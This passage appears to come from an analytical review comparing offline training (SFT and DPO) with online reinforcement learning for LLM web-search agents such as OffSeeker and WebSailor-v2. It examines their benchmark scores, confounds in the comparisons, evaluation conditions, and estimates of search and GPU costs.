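| DeepDive-9B | Online RL | | 15.1 | 6.3 | | 38.0 | |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | | |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | | |

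OffSeeker, which has no online stage, roughly matches WebExplorer, an agent of the same size. Each leads on three benchmarks, and their averages are 35.9 and 36.2, respectively. OffSeeker beats WebSailor-32B, an older and larger agent trained online, on BrowseComp-ZH (26.6% to 25.5%), but it loses to WebSailor-32B on GAIA and XBench and is far behind WebSailor-v2.

The scores before and after each final training stage are more useful than the ranking. DPO raised OffSeeker's scores by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Online RL raised WebSailor-v2's by 6.7 to 15.8 points and hardly changed DeepDive's on the BrowseComp tests. Online RL can therefore add much more than DPO did here, but not reliably.

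These comparisons don't isolate the effect of online versus offline training, because the agents also differ in their base models, training questions and SFT data. In an earlier comparison of the SFT stages, Zhou and colleagues listed 13,000 samples for WebExplorer and 858 for DeepDive, compared with 33,000 for OffSeeker. OffSeeker reached most of its final performance through SFT on trajectories from stronger models. After that stage it scored 47.6% on GAIA, the same as WebExplorer after online RL.

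Evaluation conditions could matter as much as training. Zhou and colleagues tested WebExplorer themselves but took most other scores from published reports. Expanding OffSeeker's context window from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens raised its GAIA accuracy from 34.0% to 56.3%, a far larger gain than DPO produced. GAIA's text-only subset has only 103 questions, so OffSeeker's 3.9-point lead over WebExplorer there amounts to four questions.

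#### Does offline training really cost nothing in searches?

Zhou and colleagues report zero search fees for training OffSeeker, compared with more than $2,900 for WebExplorer and $4,300 for DeepDive, but their figure excludes the searches used to collect OffSeeker's trajectories on the live web. They estimate the other agents' fees by assuming 15 searches per task at $1 per 1,000 searches. On the same assumptions, the 33,000 trajectories used for SFT would have cost about $500, and the roughly 21,000 more required for the DPO pairs would have added about $300. Neither figure includes failed attempts that the filters discarded or the searches used to write the questions. Offline training probably still cost less in search fees, and anyone who reuses the released data avoids the collection fees.

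Search fees may not be the main expense. In a test, Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO for 50 steps on an 8-billion-parameter agent already trained with SFT, using 128 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. The searches cost about $350. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs, or between 1,070 and 1,600 GPU-hours for the whole run. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, the hardware would have cost at least three times as much as the searches.

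Zhou and colleagues do not give a comparable figure for the offline stages. They say that DPO ran for one epoch, but also that they chose the model after 200 steps of 512 pairs each, which would be about five passes over 21,000 pairs. Their main results also leave out the agent trained with GRPO. A comparison starting from OffSeeker's own SFT checkpoint, with the trajectories for DPO counted against its budget, would have tested their claim much more directly.

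### Does the winner change as the budget grows?

None of the comparisons above shows offline training leading at a small budget and falling behind at a large one with the same model. That pattern would be plausible, because a fixed dataset allows progress with little compute at first but eventually yields little further improvement, while an online policy keeps generating new training data. Li's reversal occurs between two model sizes, and the online method lost with the larger budget (6.1 GPU-hours) and won with the smaller one (2.8).

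A few results suggest this. When Lanchantin and colleagues gave GRPO fewer samples, its lead over offline DPO shrank. The OLMo 3 team stopped DPO early, while its online run was still improving when it ended. GRPO also overtook RAFT++ after trailing it early in training, but that result concerns filtering, not offline training.
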